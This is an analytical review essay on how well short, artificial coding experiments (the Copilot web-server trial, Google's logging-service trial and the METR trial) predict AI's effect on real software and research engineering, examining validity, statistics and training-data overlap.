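# How far short, artificial coding tasks predict AI's effect on real software and research engineering

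## What a coding experiment measures and what transfer means

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much time AI tools save programmers. In a common design, they set all participants the same task, give only some of them an AI assistant, and compare how long the two groups take. The task is usually short and self-contained, whereas much professional programming happens inside large codebases that have grown over many years, under standards that nobody has fully written down.

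External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tools, tasks, settings and outcomes other than those studied. Here, the question is whether results from short, artificial coding tasks hold for real software and research engineering. This matters in practice because people cite results outside the settings that produced them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces the most-repeated productivity figure in its literature to a single exercise, in which developers built a small web server about 55% faster with AI.

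Whether results transfer also matters for forecasts of AI progress. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by the research organisation METR, cites research on how far AI systems might replace human labour in AI research and so change its pace. Part of that labour is research engineering, which means building and running the code, experiments and infrastructure that AI research needs. A forecaster who applies the speed gain from a small exercise to this work could get the size of the acceleration badly wrong, or even its direction.

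### From timings to an effect

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people, at the same time, without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, because a programmer who has just written a program with an AI assistant can't also write it for the first time without one. The experimenter instead uses other programmers or other tasks for comparison, and randomly assigns which of them get the AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and difficulty, and even in respects that nobody thought to record. If their times then differ by more than luck would readily produce, the AI is the likely cause.

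Randomization makes groups of tasks equally difficult only on average. When Becker and colleagues randomized tasks, those in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made beforehand. Tasks in the AI group took 34% more time in the raw averages, and 19% more after a regression adjusted for the forecast difficulty.

Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but it does not show whether the result applies to other people or tasks. Shadish and colleagues distinguish it from random selection, in which researchers choose cases by chance so that they represent a population. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), the source of the web server result, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited freelancers through a job advertisement and then randomly assigned them to groups. They did not randomly select the freelancers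 from the world's programmers or the web server from the world's programming tasks. In the second chapter of their book, *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002), Shadish and colleagues cite Campbell's later recollection that the concept of "external validity" was originally meant to draw attention to the threats that randomization does not remove.

### Kinds of task and kinds of experiment

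A synthetic task, such as building a web server that no one will ever use, is written for an experiment rather than taken from work someone needed done. A greenfield task, like that one, starts from nothing or from a bare skeleton of code. A brownfield task changes or extends existing code. For example, one task in the METR trial was to repair a function that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into a new sentence at every exclamation mark.

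Synthetic tasks can be set in existing code. For example, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to edit ten files, 474 lines in all, so that a fake product could log its messages to Google's storage system.

Both that trial and the web server trial were fixed-task experiments, in which every participant gets the same task or tasks. In an own-task experiment, participants bring tasks from their real work and the researchers randomly decide which ones they do with AI. Becker and colleagues asked 16 open-source developers to list fixes and features they wanted to contribute to their projects anyway, then tossed a simulated coin for each item to decide whether the developer could use AI.

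Peng and colleagues chose a standardized task because software productivity is hard to measure, and completion times are easy to compare when everyone does the same work. Developers' own tasks take anywhere from minutes to hours, which adds noise.

### Time saved and speed

Results come in several units, and mixing them causes errors. The measure here is the one Becker and colleagues use:

change in completion time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

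A negative *S* means faster work. Someone whose completion time changes by *S* works 1 ÷ (1 + *S*) times as fast. The table gives this relative speed for the web server trial (55.8% less time), the Google trial (about 21% less) and the METR trial (19% more).

| Change in completion time | A 60-minute task now takes | Speed, as a multiple | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −55.8% | 26.5 minutes | 2.26 | +126% |
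| −21% | 47.4 minutes | 1.27 | +27% |
| +19% | 71.4 minutes | 0.84 | −16% |

Small changes look much the same whether expressed as time saved or as speed (10% less time is 1.11 times as fast), but large ones do not. In their discussion, Peng and colleagues mistakenly treat 55.8% less time as a "55.8% increase in productivity", when output per hour on their task rose by 126%. Their 95% confidence interval, from 21% to 89% less time, corresponds to working from 1.27 to about 9 times as fast. The low end matches the central estimate from Google's trial, so the two trials conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

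The conversion can also show that results that look different are similar. Paradis and colleagues mention a pooled analysis by Cui and colleagues of three field experiments, in which developers with Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before the changes join a project). If hours worked and the size of a pull request stayed the same, which is a large assumption, that is 21% less time per request, almost exactly the Google figure.

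Averaging task times before converting them to a speed multiple is safest. If two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other, the total rises from 2 hours to 2.5, or 25% more. But the average of the two speed multiples, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which looks like a 25% speedup.

### What can differ between the experiment and the work

Shadish and colleagues describe most experiments as highly local in execution and general in ambition. They build on the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who broke a study into units, treatments, observations and settings. Cronbach wrote *utos* in small letters for the instances a researcher actually sampled and *UTOS* in capitals for the domain the question was about. He used a third label, *\*UTOS*, for units, treatments, variables and settings that nobody had directly observed. For coding experiments it helps to name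 six dimensions:

- People. Freelancers, Google staff and developers with an average of five years on their own project took part in the three trials above.
- Tool. Copilot in 2022 suggested code as the programmer typed. By early 2025 the METR participants could use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own work over many steps.
- Task. It may be greenfield or brownfield, short or long, common or unusual.
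- Setting. This covers the codebase, the company's infrastructure and the reviewers.
- Outcome. Researchers have counted minutes until tests pass, minutes until a project accepts the change, and pull requests per week.
- Date. Shadish and colleagues sometimes treat time as a separate feature because it can cut across the others, and Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, add it to Cronbach's four, along with mechanisms.

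An experiment's date deserves separate attention because both the tool and people's skill with it can change in a year. Paradis and colleagues warn that an effect found with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 may not carry over to other tools or later years.

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) defines the effect inside a study as the average difference in outcome *Y* with and without treatment *T*, over the study's participants *P*, in context *c*. The target effect has the same form, but its outcome *Y\**, treatment *T\**, participants *P\** and context *c\** may each differ from the study's. For each possible difference, the researcher needs an argument that it doesn't matter or a way to adjust for it. Egami and Hartman add that "no experiment is universally externally valid", so anyone who judges a result has to name the target first. For software, the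 target is all the work about which someone wants a conclusion, weighted by the hours it takes.

How much of an experiment's result must transfer depends on how the result will be used. Egami and Hartman distinguish generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing only its sign, which requires weaker assumptions. A forecast of AI research needs the size, and the three trials above differ even in sign. Findley and colleagues distinguish inference from a sample to the population it came from and inference to a different population, which is generally harder. Applying a figure from a web server exercise to research engineering requires the second kind of inference.

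Running an experiment in a real workplace doesn't ensure that its results transfer to other settings. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, gives the common view that laboratory experiments offer strong internal validity (confidence that the treatment caused the difference) and field experiments greater external validity (confidence that the result holds elsewhere). Shadish and colleagues, however, regard the distinction between laboratory and field as logically independent of the one between internal and external validity. The METR trial supports their view. It used real tasks, but Becker and colleagues still caution that the slowdown they found is consistent with substantial speedups on small greenfield projects.

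### Why the task drops out of sight

None of these schemes has a letter for the task. In an own-task experiment the tasks are the units, so a researcher can count them, describe them and compare them with the wider body of work, whereas in a fixed-task experiment the task is part of the background.

Egami and Hartman distinguish the two situations by whether the feature varies within the experiment. In their example, researchers who run a voter turnout campaign across all of Florida, in both safe and competitive districts, can reweight the results for a state with a different mix. If they run it in only one safe district, they have no data on competitive districts to reweight. A trial with a single programming task likewise has no data on other tasks. To generalize from it, the researcher must name the features through which context alters the effect, such as the size of the codebase or the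 programmer's familiarity with it, and assume that nothing else matters, which randomization can't ensure.

The usual statistics hide the problem. Suppose *n* programmers each do the same *m* tasks, and the benefit of AI varies from task to task with variance *A* and from person to person with variance *B*. As an estimate of the average benefit across all such people and tasks, the result has a variance of roughly

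*A*/*m* + *B*/*n*

Adding participants shrinks the second term, but with only one task the first term stays at *A*, which the experiment cannot estimate. The published confidence interval reflects only the second term, so it covers how the result might vary with other programmers on this task but not how it might vary on other tasks.

Psychologists have argued for decades over the same mistake, with words, faces and actors instead of programming tasks. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that when brain-imaging researchers ignore variation among the items they show people, their statistics hold only for those exact items. In the paper's simulations, results were most overstated when there were many participants and few items. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, attributes the problem to researchers modeling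 people as a sample from a population but rarely doing the same for stimuli or tasks, even when they plainly mean to generalize over them.

Training in psychology offers limited protection against generalizing from too few examples. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, asked psychology students and faculty to judge a fictional study that drew a conclusion about men and women from one man and one woman asking for directions. Respondents largely overlooked the flaw unless the wording made it obvious, for instance by naming the pair Frank and Judy. The problem applies only partly to coding trials, because both conditions use the same programming task, and Wells and Windschitl note that an item appearing in both conditions does not bias the comparison between them. The result still may not hold for other tasks, and their remedy of plain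 naming helps here too. Readers are more likely to wonder about other programs when told "Copilot cut the time to write this web server by 55.8%" than when told "AI makes programmers 55.8% faster."

### Whether the clock measures productivity

Construct validity concerns a different inference, from what the researchers measured to the general idea they say it represents. In the web server trial, timing stopped at the first submission that passed twelve automatic tests, and at Google the task was complete when all tests passed. Both are completion criteria, rules that decide when a task counts as done. Whether "minutes until the tests pass" represents productivity is a question of construct validity, and it would arise even if nobody wanted to generalize to another task.

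A coding experiment may measure only part of what "productivity" means. Paradis and colleagues cite the SPACE framework, which divides developer productivity into satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency, but they study only time on task, which is one part of it. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025) lists two separate limitations. Its external validity is limited because its projects were not replicas of an industrial codebase, and its construct validity is limited because its measure of productivity omitted maintenance, security and reuse.

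Measures from real workplaces also have the second problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's drive to double output, acknowledges that pull-request counts capture only activity and that its short-term quality checks miss defects and maintainability. Becker and colleagues add that developers can raise such counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Studies also differ widely in the measures they choose. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, reports that productivity research is highly varied and fragmented.

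The two doubts need to be addressed separately. A researcher could draw a thousand tasks at random from a company's records, stop the clock when the tests pass, and estimate completion time very well, but the company cares only partly about that time. Counting every later repair would improve the measure, but if all the tasks involved web servers, the results might apply only to web servers. Even with a sound concept, the researcher must still choose which version of the outcome to use. Egami and Hartman observe that outcomes measured one year and two years after a treatment can be indistinguishable in theory and still show very different effects. For software, defect counts one month and two years after release both measure quality, and an AI tool could improve the first while worsening the second.

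## The HTTP server experiment and why its task suited the tool

The web server trial ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before GitHub opened Copilot to the general public. Peng and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and 95 programmers accepted the job. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without it. Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they had six years' coding experience on average. Both groups could search the web and use sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, so the trial measured what Copilot added to those resources.

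An HTTP server receives requests for web pages over a network and sends back files. Participants had instructions to write a "toy HTTP server engine" in JavaScript that took a request as text and returned the reply as text, with no network connection. The instructions also gave the code to return for each kind of error and the exact layout of a reply. Everyone started from a skeleton project with twelve tests, which they could read but not change. The clock ran from when a participant's copy of the project was created until a submission passed all twelve tests.

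Participants who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and pay fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes. Thirty-five people in each group finished, averaging 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without it, which gives the figure of 55.8% less time.

### The case for a standard task

When everyone does the same task, neither group can get harder work than the other, as the AI group did in the METR trial. The web server trial also recorded times and tested the code automatically, so nobody had to remember how long the job took or judge whether it was done. Other researchers can reuse a standard task, as Google did when it adapted the web server task for its own engineers.

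Programmers' times still vary when they all do the same task. The p-value that Peng and colleagues report, 0.0017, implies that individual times within the groups had a standard deviation of nearly two hours. If each developer does several tasks, some with AI and some without, researchers can compare developers with themselves and remove much of that variation. They can't do this with a single standard task, because a developer's second attempt would benefit from the first.

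### How far the estimate could move

The two averages leave out everyone who didn't finish. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's announcement of the trial, gives completion rates of 78% with Copilot and 70% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if Copilot helped some people finish who would otherwise have failed, the two sets of finishers are not comparable, even though the original groups were. About one in ten of the Copilot finishers would have no counterpart in the control group. Slow finishers among them would have raised the Copilot group's average time and hidden some of the benefit, while fast ones would have exaggerated it.

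Five people in the Copilot group never completed the sign-up and began the task without the tool. Counting them as Copilot users dilutes the tool's measured effect. Dropping them could bias the comparison, because people who don't complete a sign-up may differ from those who do, and randomization makes the groups comparable only as originally assigned.

The four longest times, all above 300 minutes, instead widen the gap between the groups, because all four belonged to the control group. Based on the published average, the 35 control finishers took about 5,631 minutes in total. The slowest four took at least 1,200 of those minutes, so the other 31 averaged at most 143. Without those four, the Copilot group's average is at most 50% lower than the control group's.

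The table applies the same kind of arithmetic to each problem. The assumed times are illustrations, chosen to show how sensitive the result is.

| Assumption | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| As published | −55.8% |
| Leave out the extra Copilot finishers, assuming they averaged 150 minutes | −61% |
| Leave out the extra Copilot finishers, assuming they averaged 30 minutes | −53% |
| Leave out the five people without Copilot, assuming all finished at the control group's average | −65% |
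| Leave out the four control times above 300 minutes | −50% at most |

Peng and colleagues say their result holds without the four long times. Whether to leave them out depends on what caused them. If Copilot saves people from getting stuck for hours, avoiding such times is part of its benefit. But the long times may also reflect breaks, which the clock counted, or a weaker incentive to hurry, since participants who had passed 150 minutes could no longer earn more by finishing sooner.

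The published confidence interval, 21% to 89%, seems to have been calculated by dividing the interval for the difference in minutes by the control group's average, as though that average were certain. Allowing for its uncertainty would probably lower the 89% upper end, which implies that Copilot users averaged only 18 minutes. A large saving on this task is still the most likely explanation of the data, but the claim that it was "more than half" is less certain than an estimate reported to a decimal place implies.

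The job advertisement also told participants what the trial was about. It named Copilot, called it a productivity tool and gave an hour as the longest expected time, so the control group knew they were working without a tool meant to make them more productive. Afterwards both groups estimated Copilot's benefit, though the control group had seen only a one-minute demonstration. Both averaged 35%, which suggests the estimates reflected expectations at least as much as experience. Peng and colleagues call 35% an underestimate compared with the measured 55.8% reduction in completion time. But if participants meant a 35% rise in productivity, that equals only 26% less time, so they underestimated by more.

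### The task's features

GitHub said it designed its tests around typical tasks from a developer's day. Writing the toy server resembles some daily work but leaves out much of what surrounds that work, and each omission could change Copilot's advantage.

The task involved almost no existing code, so participants didn't have to find the right file or work out why an earlier programmer had done something, and Copilot's suggestions had little to conflict with. Participants could therefore spend more of their time writing new code, the part of the job that Copilot in 2022 was built to speed up. A tool that cuts writing time by 60% shortens the whole task by 54% if writing takes up 90% of it, but by only 18% if writing takes up 30%.

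Participants received a complete specification as a comment in the file where they were to write their code. Copilot based its suggestions on the surrounding code and comments, so participants could get relevant suggestions without first describing the problem themselves. In ordinary work, programmers may spend much of their time finding out what users want, and a tool that generates code from a clear description saves none of that time.

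The visible tests made Copilot's suggestions quick to check. They helped both groups, but probably helped Copilot users more, since those users had more code that they hadn't written. Someone could accept a whole function, run the tests and move on without fully understanding it. Where tests are missing or incomplete, the programmer has to read the code, which uses up some of the time saved by generating it.

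Nobody reviewed the finished programs or had to maintain them. The trial therefore overstated the total saving if code written with Copilot takes longer to review or needs more repairs, and understated it if that code is cleaner than what the programmer would have written. Speed-related pay gave participants in both groups a reason to do no more than pass the tests, and they would not have to fix or extend the program later.

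Taken together, these features probably favoured Copilot, but Peng and colleagues varied none of them, so their data can't show how much each contributed.

### Overlap with training data

Small web servers like the toy server in the experiment are also common in tutorials and public projects. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on 54 million public code repositories, according to *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022). Codex had therefore very likely learned from many such servers.

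Programmers write plenty of code that resembles published code, and they can expect a similar time saving on it. The result is biased as an estimate for code with few public counterparts, such as a company's internal system. Web search partly offsets the tool's advantage by giving the control group access to the same examples, but they had to find, read and adapt them.

In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) gave Codex 115 Python exercises from a programming practice site, and it solved 111 without being shown any worked examples. They then gave it only the opening sentence of 88 exercises in which that sentence didn't reveal the goal, and it still produced the full accepted solution to 33. When they changed the goal of 20 exercises, for instance from adding the numbers in a set to multiplying them, Codex failed 17, often by returning the solution to the original exercise.

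Codex could also adapt to changes in a familiar problem. In the same experiments, Karmakar and D'Ambros changed the numbers in Fizz Buzz, a well-known interview exercise about divisibility, and Codex solved nearly every version. The toy server was a familiar kind of program with a few unusual requirements, so it may have been more like these variants than like the exercises Codex had apparently memorized.

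In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated the private code that many companies use. They took 101 problems involving pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data, and renamed parts of the library, so that "pandas" became "monkey" and the function "isin" became "iscontain". Codex's share of correct attempts fell from 18.88% to 1.47%. Part of that fall reflects missing information, since no programmer could guess the new names without documentation. But documentation did not readily solve the problem for the models of the time. When Zan and colleagues gave a much smaller model the documentation for exactly the functions it needed, its success rate rose only from 0.95% to 2.14%.

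Models can train on such a test once someone publishes it. In *EVOR* (2024), a newer model, CodeLlama, solved 80.2% of the renamed problems without extra help. The problems had been on GitHub since 2022, and the researchers suspected that CodeLlama had trained on them.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gave models substantial changes to make in existing codebases. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of 731 tasks from public projects but only 15.7% of 276 tasks from private code bought from startups. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, so the gap may not be entirely due to models having seen the public code in training. Deng and colleagues had also picked public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and they attributed the gap to the difficulty of navigating enterprise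 codebases.

Private tasks can be harder for other reasons too. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compares a public collection of Java problems with a proprietary one. The proprietary problems had much shorter descriptions that often left out important details. Their solutions were also larger, adding 2.6 new files on average, while solutions to the public problems added hardly any.

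A better comparison keeps the task the same and changes only how familiar it looks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues took real problems from well-known public projects and disguised them by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the problem descriptions, without changing what the programs did. The four models they tested had success rates 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised problems. On problems newer than the models, the same disguise didn't reduce success, although agents needed more steps. This makes it unlikely that the models did worse on the older problems simply because the disguise made them harder to solve.

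Memory also seems to matter when models answer questions about code. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on questions about software projects fell from 6.97 to 5.97 when they were posted after its training data ended, and a Claude model's fell from 6.59 to 5.44. The newer questions may have been harder, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the disguised problems.

Other results point the opposite way. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much better eight open-source models did on material they had probably seen than on new material. The advantage was unexpectedly small for every model on two collections of software bugs and security flaws that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. The fact that test material is public therefore doesn't show how much a model gained from memory.

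None of these figures can be used to correct the 55.8%, because the recent studies measure how often a model succeeds alone, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how long people took with a tool whose suggestions they could reject or repair. A 14-point fall in success could delay a programmer by a few seconds or an afternoon, depending on how quickly the programmer notices the error. Today's agents can also search a private codebase for the names they need. The 2022 tests of Codex, which are closer to the trial, suggest that familiarity increased the time saved, though by an unknown amount. Researchers could have measured this effect by asking half the participants to write an equally simple server for an invented, fully documented protocol and comparing Copilot's benefit on the two tasks.

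### Was 55.8% an upper bound?

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a standardized task rather than collaboration on large professional projects, that the benefits may vary with the task and the programming language, and that they didn't examine code quality. Yet in the same discussion they consider what the result would mean if it applied to the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations, who earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and suggest "a notable impact on GDP growth." They present this as a hypothetical, but it assumes that the result generalizes well beyond the task they studied, which their caveats leave uncertain.

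Kokotajlo (2022), in *Linkpost*, shared GitHub's announcement on the forum LessWrong a day after it appeared and advised against taking it very seriously before independent experiments. In the comments, Erich Grunewald called the result a probable upper bound on Copilot's benefit. He argued that the task was common and clearly defined, with many examples online, and that JavaScript's popularity gave Copilot plenty of training data. He added that most programmers spend their days changing existing code, which takes more thinking and reading and less typing.

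Julian Bradshaw disagreed with the last reason. In Bradshaw's experience, Copilot was best at extending code, because it could predict from the rest of the file, and it soon went wrong when starting from scratch. Grunewald replied that the important factor was how many lines a programmer adds or changes per hour. This is more useful than distinguishing new code from existing code, since someone adding a routine feature to an old project may type a lot. Another commenter, Tao Lin, reported getting far more value from Copilot on JavaScript web servers than on other programs.

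Later results have mostly supported Grunewald's guess. *Vibe Coding* finds that every study extending the work to a broader population has shown a smaller gain than GitHub's figure, although the consulting firm McKinsey found about the same savings in a laboratory study of more than forty of its own developers. The participants' experience may matter as well as the task. Peng and colleagues estimated that each additional year of programming experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, but only 70 participants finished, so that pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

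"Upper bound" is still too strong if it means a limit that no task could exceed. The trial's estimate might be too low because of the five people without Copilot, and another task, such as a routine program in an unfamiliar language, might suit the tool even better. The upper bound was a reasonable forecast for average ordinary programming with the Copilot of 2022, but it can't limit what later tools do.

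### Other small tasks, smaller gains

If a short, common, self-contained task were enough to produce a large speedup, other early experiments should have found one. Vaithilingam and colleagues asked 24 people, nearly all students, to write small Python programs that edited a data file, collected the links on a web page or drew a graph. Each participant did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, an older tool that suggests only the next word of code. They had up to 20 minutes for each task.

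Completed tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it. This difference of about 10% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Participants failed five tasks with Copilot and two without it. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot that led to long debugging. If every unfinished task is counted as taking the full 20 minutes, both averages fall between 11½ and 11¾ minutes, so the small apparent gain came largely from leaving out failures.

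The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit. One participant took more than 20 minutes on the easiest task with Copilot; without that person, the Copilot average for that task falls from 6 minutes 11 seconds to 4 minutes 11 seconds, against 7 minutes 1 second with IntelliSense. This outlier made Copilot look worse, whereas the extreme times in the web server trial were all in the control group and made Copilot look better. In this experiment, 19 of the 24 participants still preferred Copilot, many because it gave them a starting point.

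Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (2024). Their 24 participants had about 15 minutes for each of three Python tasks: analysing text, transforming a data file and producing a PDF. They did one with Copilot, one with a GPT-3 chatbot and one with only a web browser. Participants completed about 65% more requirements with either assistant than with the browser alone, with no detectable difference in code quality.

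Weber and colleagues found that participants completed 65% more requirements per minute with AI, which corresponds to about 39% less time for each one. That is a substantial saving, but smaller than the 56% reduction in time in the web server trial, which the researchers say their result matches. In a pilot, an assistant given the requirements could complete the tasks entirely, so they limited how much the AI could do alone by splitting the instructions into smaller steps and supplying starting code that participants had to extend. One participant still copied in the descriptions, let Copilot write most of the program and finished in just under four minutes, apparently without checking it thoroughly. Another remarked that ordinary work rarely comes with task descriptions ready to copy.

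Time lost to mistakes is a more likely explanation for why these results differ than overlap with training data, because editing data files and drawing graphs are also among the most common things people do in Python. On a ten-minute task, one wrong suggestion can waste all the time the tool saved, especially for a student who doesn't know the library involved. The web server took the control group more than two and a half hours on average, which left more time to save, and its twelve tests exposed errors quickly.

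## Standard tasks set inside existing code

Researchers can make a task more realistic while still giving everyone the same one. In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do an assigned task in the editor and codebase they used every day.

The engineers acted as a team supporting a fictional wearable product that reports where its user is walking. They had to write a C++ service that stored these reports in a file on Google's internal storage system and cleared the file whenever the user began a new walk. They didn't know the 474 lines of code they started from, so they had to learn how the code worked and what Google's standards for such systems required. They also had to update the tests and build files.

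Half the engineers worked with three AI features in their editor, and the other half switched them off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, another adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and the third wrote or changed code in response to a written request. None was a coding agent. All the engineers had received training in the features beforehand, so the trial measured the benefit to people who knew the tools. It may have overstated that benefit, because some engineers in the control group had to give up features they normally used.

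### How Google designed its task

Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025) began with two criteria for the task, which they describe in *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*. Engineers had to be able to finish it on their own in less than 2.5 hours, a block of time they could reasonably set aside in their calendars. The task also had to be "enterprise grade", meaning that most of Google's back-end engineers could expect such work in their daily jobs and that it involved writing, building and testing code. This excluded toy problems and the puzzles programmers practise for job interviews.

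The engineering team then brainstormed, using the web server task as a guide, and chose the logging service. In both tasks, the participant writes a small program that takes in messages and handles them according to a written specification. Google's version adds existing files, internal infrastructure and the company's own build system.

The team then ran pilot sessions in which each engineer had 1.5 hours to do the task, with or without AI, while the lead researcher watched and adjusted the instructions. Another engineer was on call to answer questions and help change the task. The first version was too long for anyone to finish in time, so the team kept revising it until three engineers in a row finished in time without help. This took eight sessions.

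Three successes in a row are weak evidence that most people can finish in that time. Even if each pilot engineer had only a 50% chance of finishing, eight sessions would include three successes in a row about 42% of the time. In the trial, engineers averaged 104 minutes on the task, longer than the pilot limit.

Making the task feasible also affected what the trial could measure, because revising a task each time someone gets stuck removes the kind of obstacles that take up much of an ordinary working day. AI might have helped with those obstacles, for instance by explaining an unfamiliar system, or made them worse by suggesting plausible code that didn't work. The revisions could therefore have pushed the estimate in either direction. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution, and that keeping the task short limits how far their result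 generalizes.

The instructions also supplied knowledge that engineers might otherwise have had to find. For example, they told participants to put Google's data retention policy in the name of any new log file. In ordinary work, an engineer might learn of such a rule only when a reviewer objects. Having such knowledge supplied may be why engineers who rated themselves as experts in Google's logging systems were no faster than the others. Paradis and colleagues suggest instead that their participants were too similar for a difference to show.

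Google used only one task, for practical reasons. The team found it hard to design even one that suited engineers with varied knowledge, and thought a second of similar difficulty would be infeasible. Taking part already took up to four hours, including questionnaires and training, and the whole project lasted almost a year. As with the web server task, the trial therefore can't show how much AI's benefit varies from task to task.

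In a survey after the task, Google asked participants how important similar tasks were in their everyday work. Other researchers could at least ask the same question. The answers can help them identify a task that hardly anyone does, although a single task still wouldn't be a representative sample.

### Three estimates from one trial

The 47 engineers who finished with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by the 46 who finished without it. Paradis and colleagues instead compared the logarithms of the times, a common method that compares times by ratio and so reduces the influence of a few very long sessions. They then used a regression to adjust for how many hours a day engineers usually coded, how senior they were and how often they used AI tools. The table gives all three results, with the first two intervals calculated from the published figures.

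| Comparison | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | −16% | −33% to +7% |
| Logarithms of the times | about −25% | −43% to −2% |
| Logarithms, adjusted for the engineers' characteristics | −21% | −40% to +3% |

The 16% and 25% estimates differ because times varied more in the AI group, with a standard deviation of about 64 minutes against 55 in the other group, and long sessions raise an ordinary average more than a logarithmic one. A company that wants to know how many hours it would save needs the ordinary average, which here gives the smallest estimate and is compatible with no saving.

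The paper's statement that AI significantly shortened the task is based on the unadjusted comparison of logarithms, which is the only statistically significant one (p = 0.038). After adjustment, the p-value rises to 0.086 because randomization happened to put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of engineers normally coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. Engineers who coded that much took about 32% less time than the others, after allowing for whether they had AI, so the AI group would probably have been somewhat faster even if the AI had no effect.

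The groups differed by 0.16 in their share of heavy coders, and being a heavy coder lowered the logarithm of an engineer's time by 0.38. Multiplying the two gives a head start of 0.06 on the logarithmic scale, which accounts for the fall in AI's estimated effect from about 0.30 to 0.24.

Adjustment often makes an estimate more precise, because it removes some of the variation between people. Here it moved the estimate towards zero but left the standard error at 0.14, because the engineers' characteristics explained only about a tenth of the variation in times.

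The adjusted figure is better because engineers reported their coding hours before they were assigned to a group, so having AI for the task couldn't have affected their answers. The adjustment changes whether the result is statistically significant, but both estimates point to a moderate saving of very uncertain size. If the true figure is 21%, a trial would need about 250 engineers to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Paradis, Murillo and colleagues warn other teams that they will probably need more than 100 engineers.

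### Why Google's figure is smaller

Google's 21% is well under half of the 55.8% from the web server trial. Paradis and colleagues suggest that the AI tools may have differed in important ways, but they think the participants are a more likely reason. Peng and colleagues recruited freelancers, about half of whom earned less than $10,000 a year, while Google's participants were all full-time engineers who had been with the company for at least a year. Paradis and colleagues add that their estimate is close to the one Cui and colleagues got, also from company employees. Paradis and colleagues don't mention the task as a possible cause, although they deliberately made theirs more complex than the web server.

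Becker and colleagues, who ran the METR trial, put more weight on the task and the codebase. They consider the web server task unrepresentative and probably familiar to the AI from its training data. They also class Google's task as synthetic and closer to greenfield work than their own. To explain why their developers gained less than the participants in either trial, they point to the size of the codebases and how well the developers knew them. They don't directly address the gap between Google's result and the web server result, but their reasoning suggests that Google's engineers gained less because they had more existing code to understand and worked with internal systems that appear in no public tutorial.

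The evidence is weak either way. If less experienced programmers benefit more from AI, as the web server trial weakly suggested, the difference in participants could explain some of the gap. Google's data weakly suggest the opposite, since engineers who coded for five or more hours a day took about 35% less time with AI and the others only 13% less, though that difference is no larger than its standard error. As for the codebase, Google builds its AI tools for its own developers and code, so its internal systems may have hindered those tools less than a private codebase would hinder Copilot.

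Google's tools were two years newer than the Copilot used in the web server trial. If they were also better, they should have produced a larger saving, and differences in the people and the task would have to account for more than the observed gap between the two estimates. Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Paradis and colleagues call their estimate "significantly smaller" than the earlier one without reporting a test of the difference, and the two confidence intervals overlap between 21% and 40% less time.

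The two trials differ in people, tool and task, so they can't show which of these produced the gap. The table omits the tool and gives the change in completion time that each remaining explanation predicts.

| People and task | If only people matter | If only the task matters | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, web server | −56% | −56% | −56% |
| Google engineers, web server | −21% | −56% | Not tested |
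| Freelancers, logging service | −56% | −21% | Not tested |
| Google engineers, logging service | −21% | −21% | −21% |

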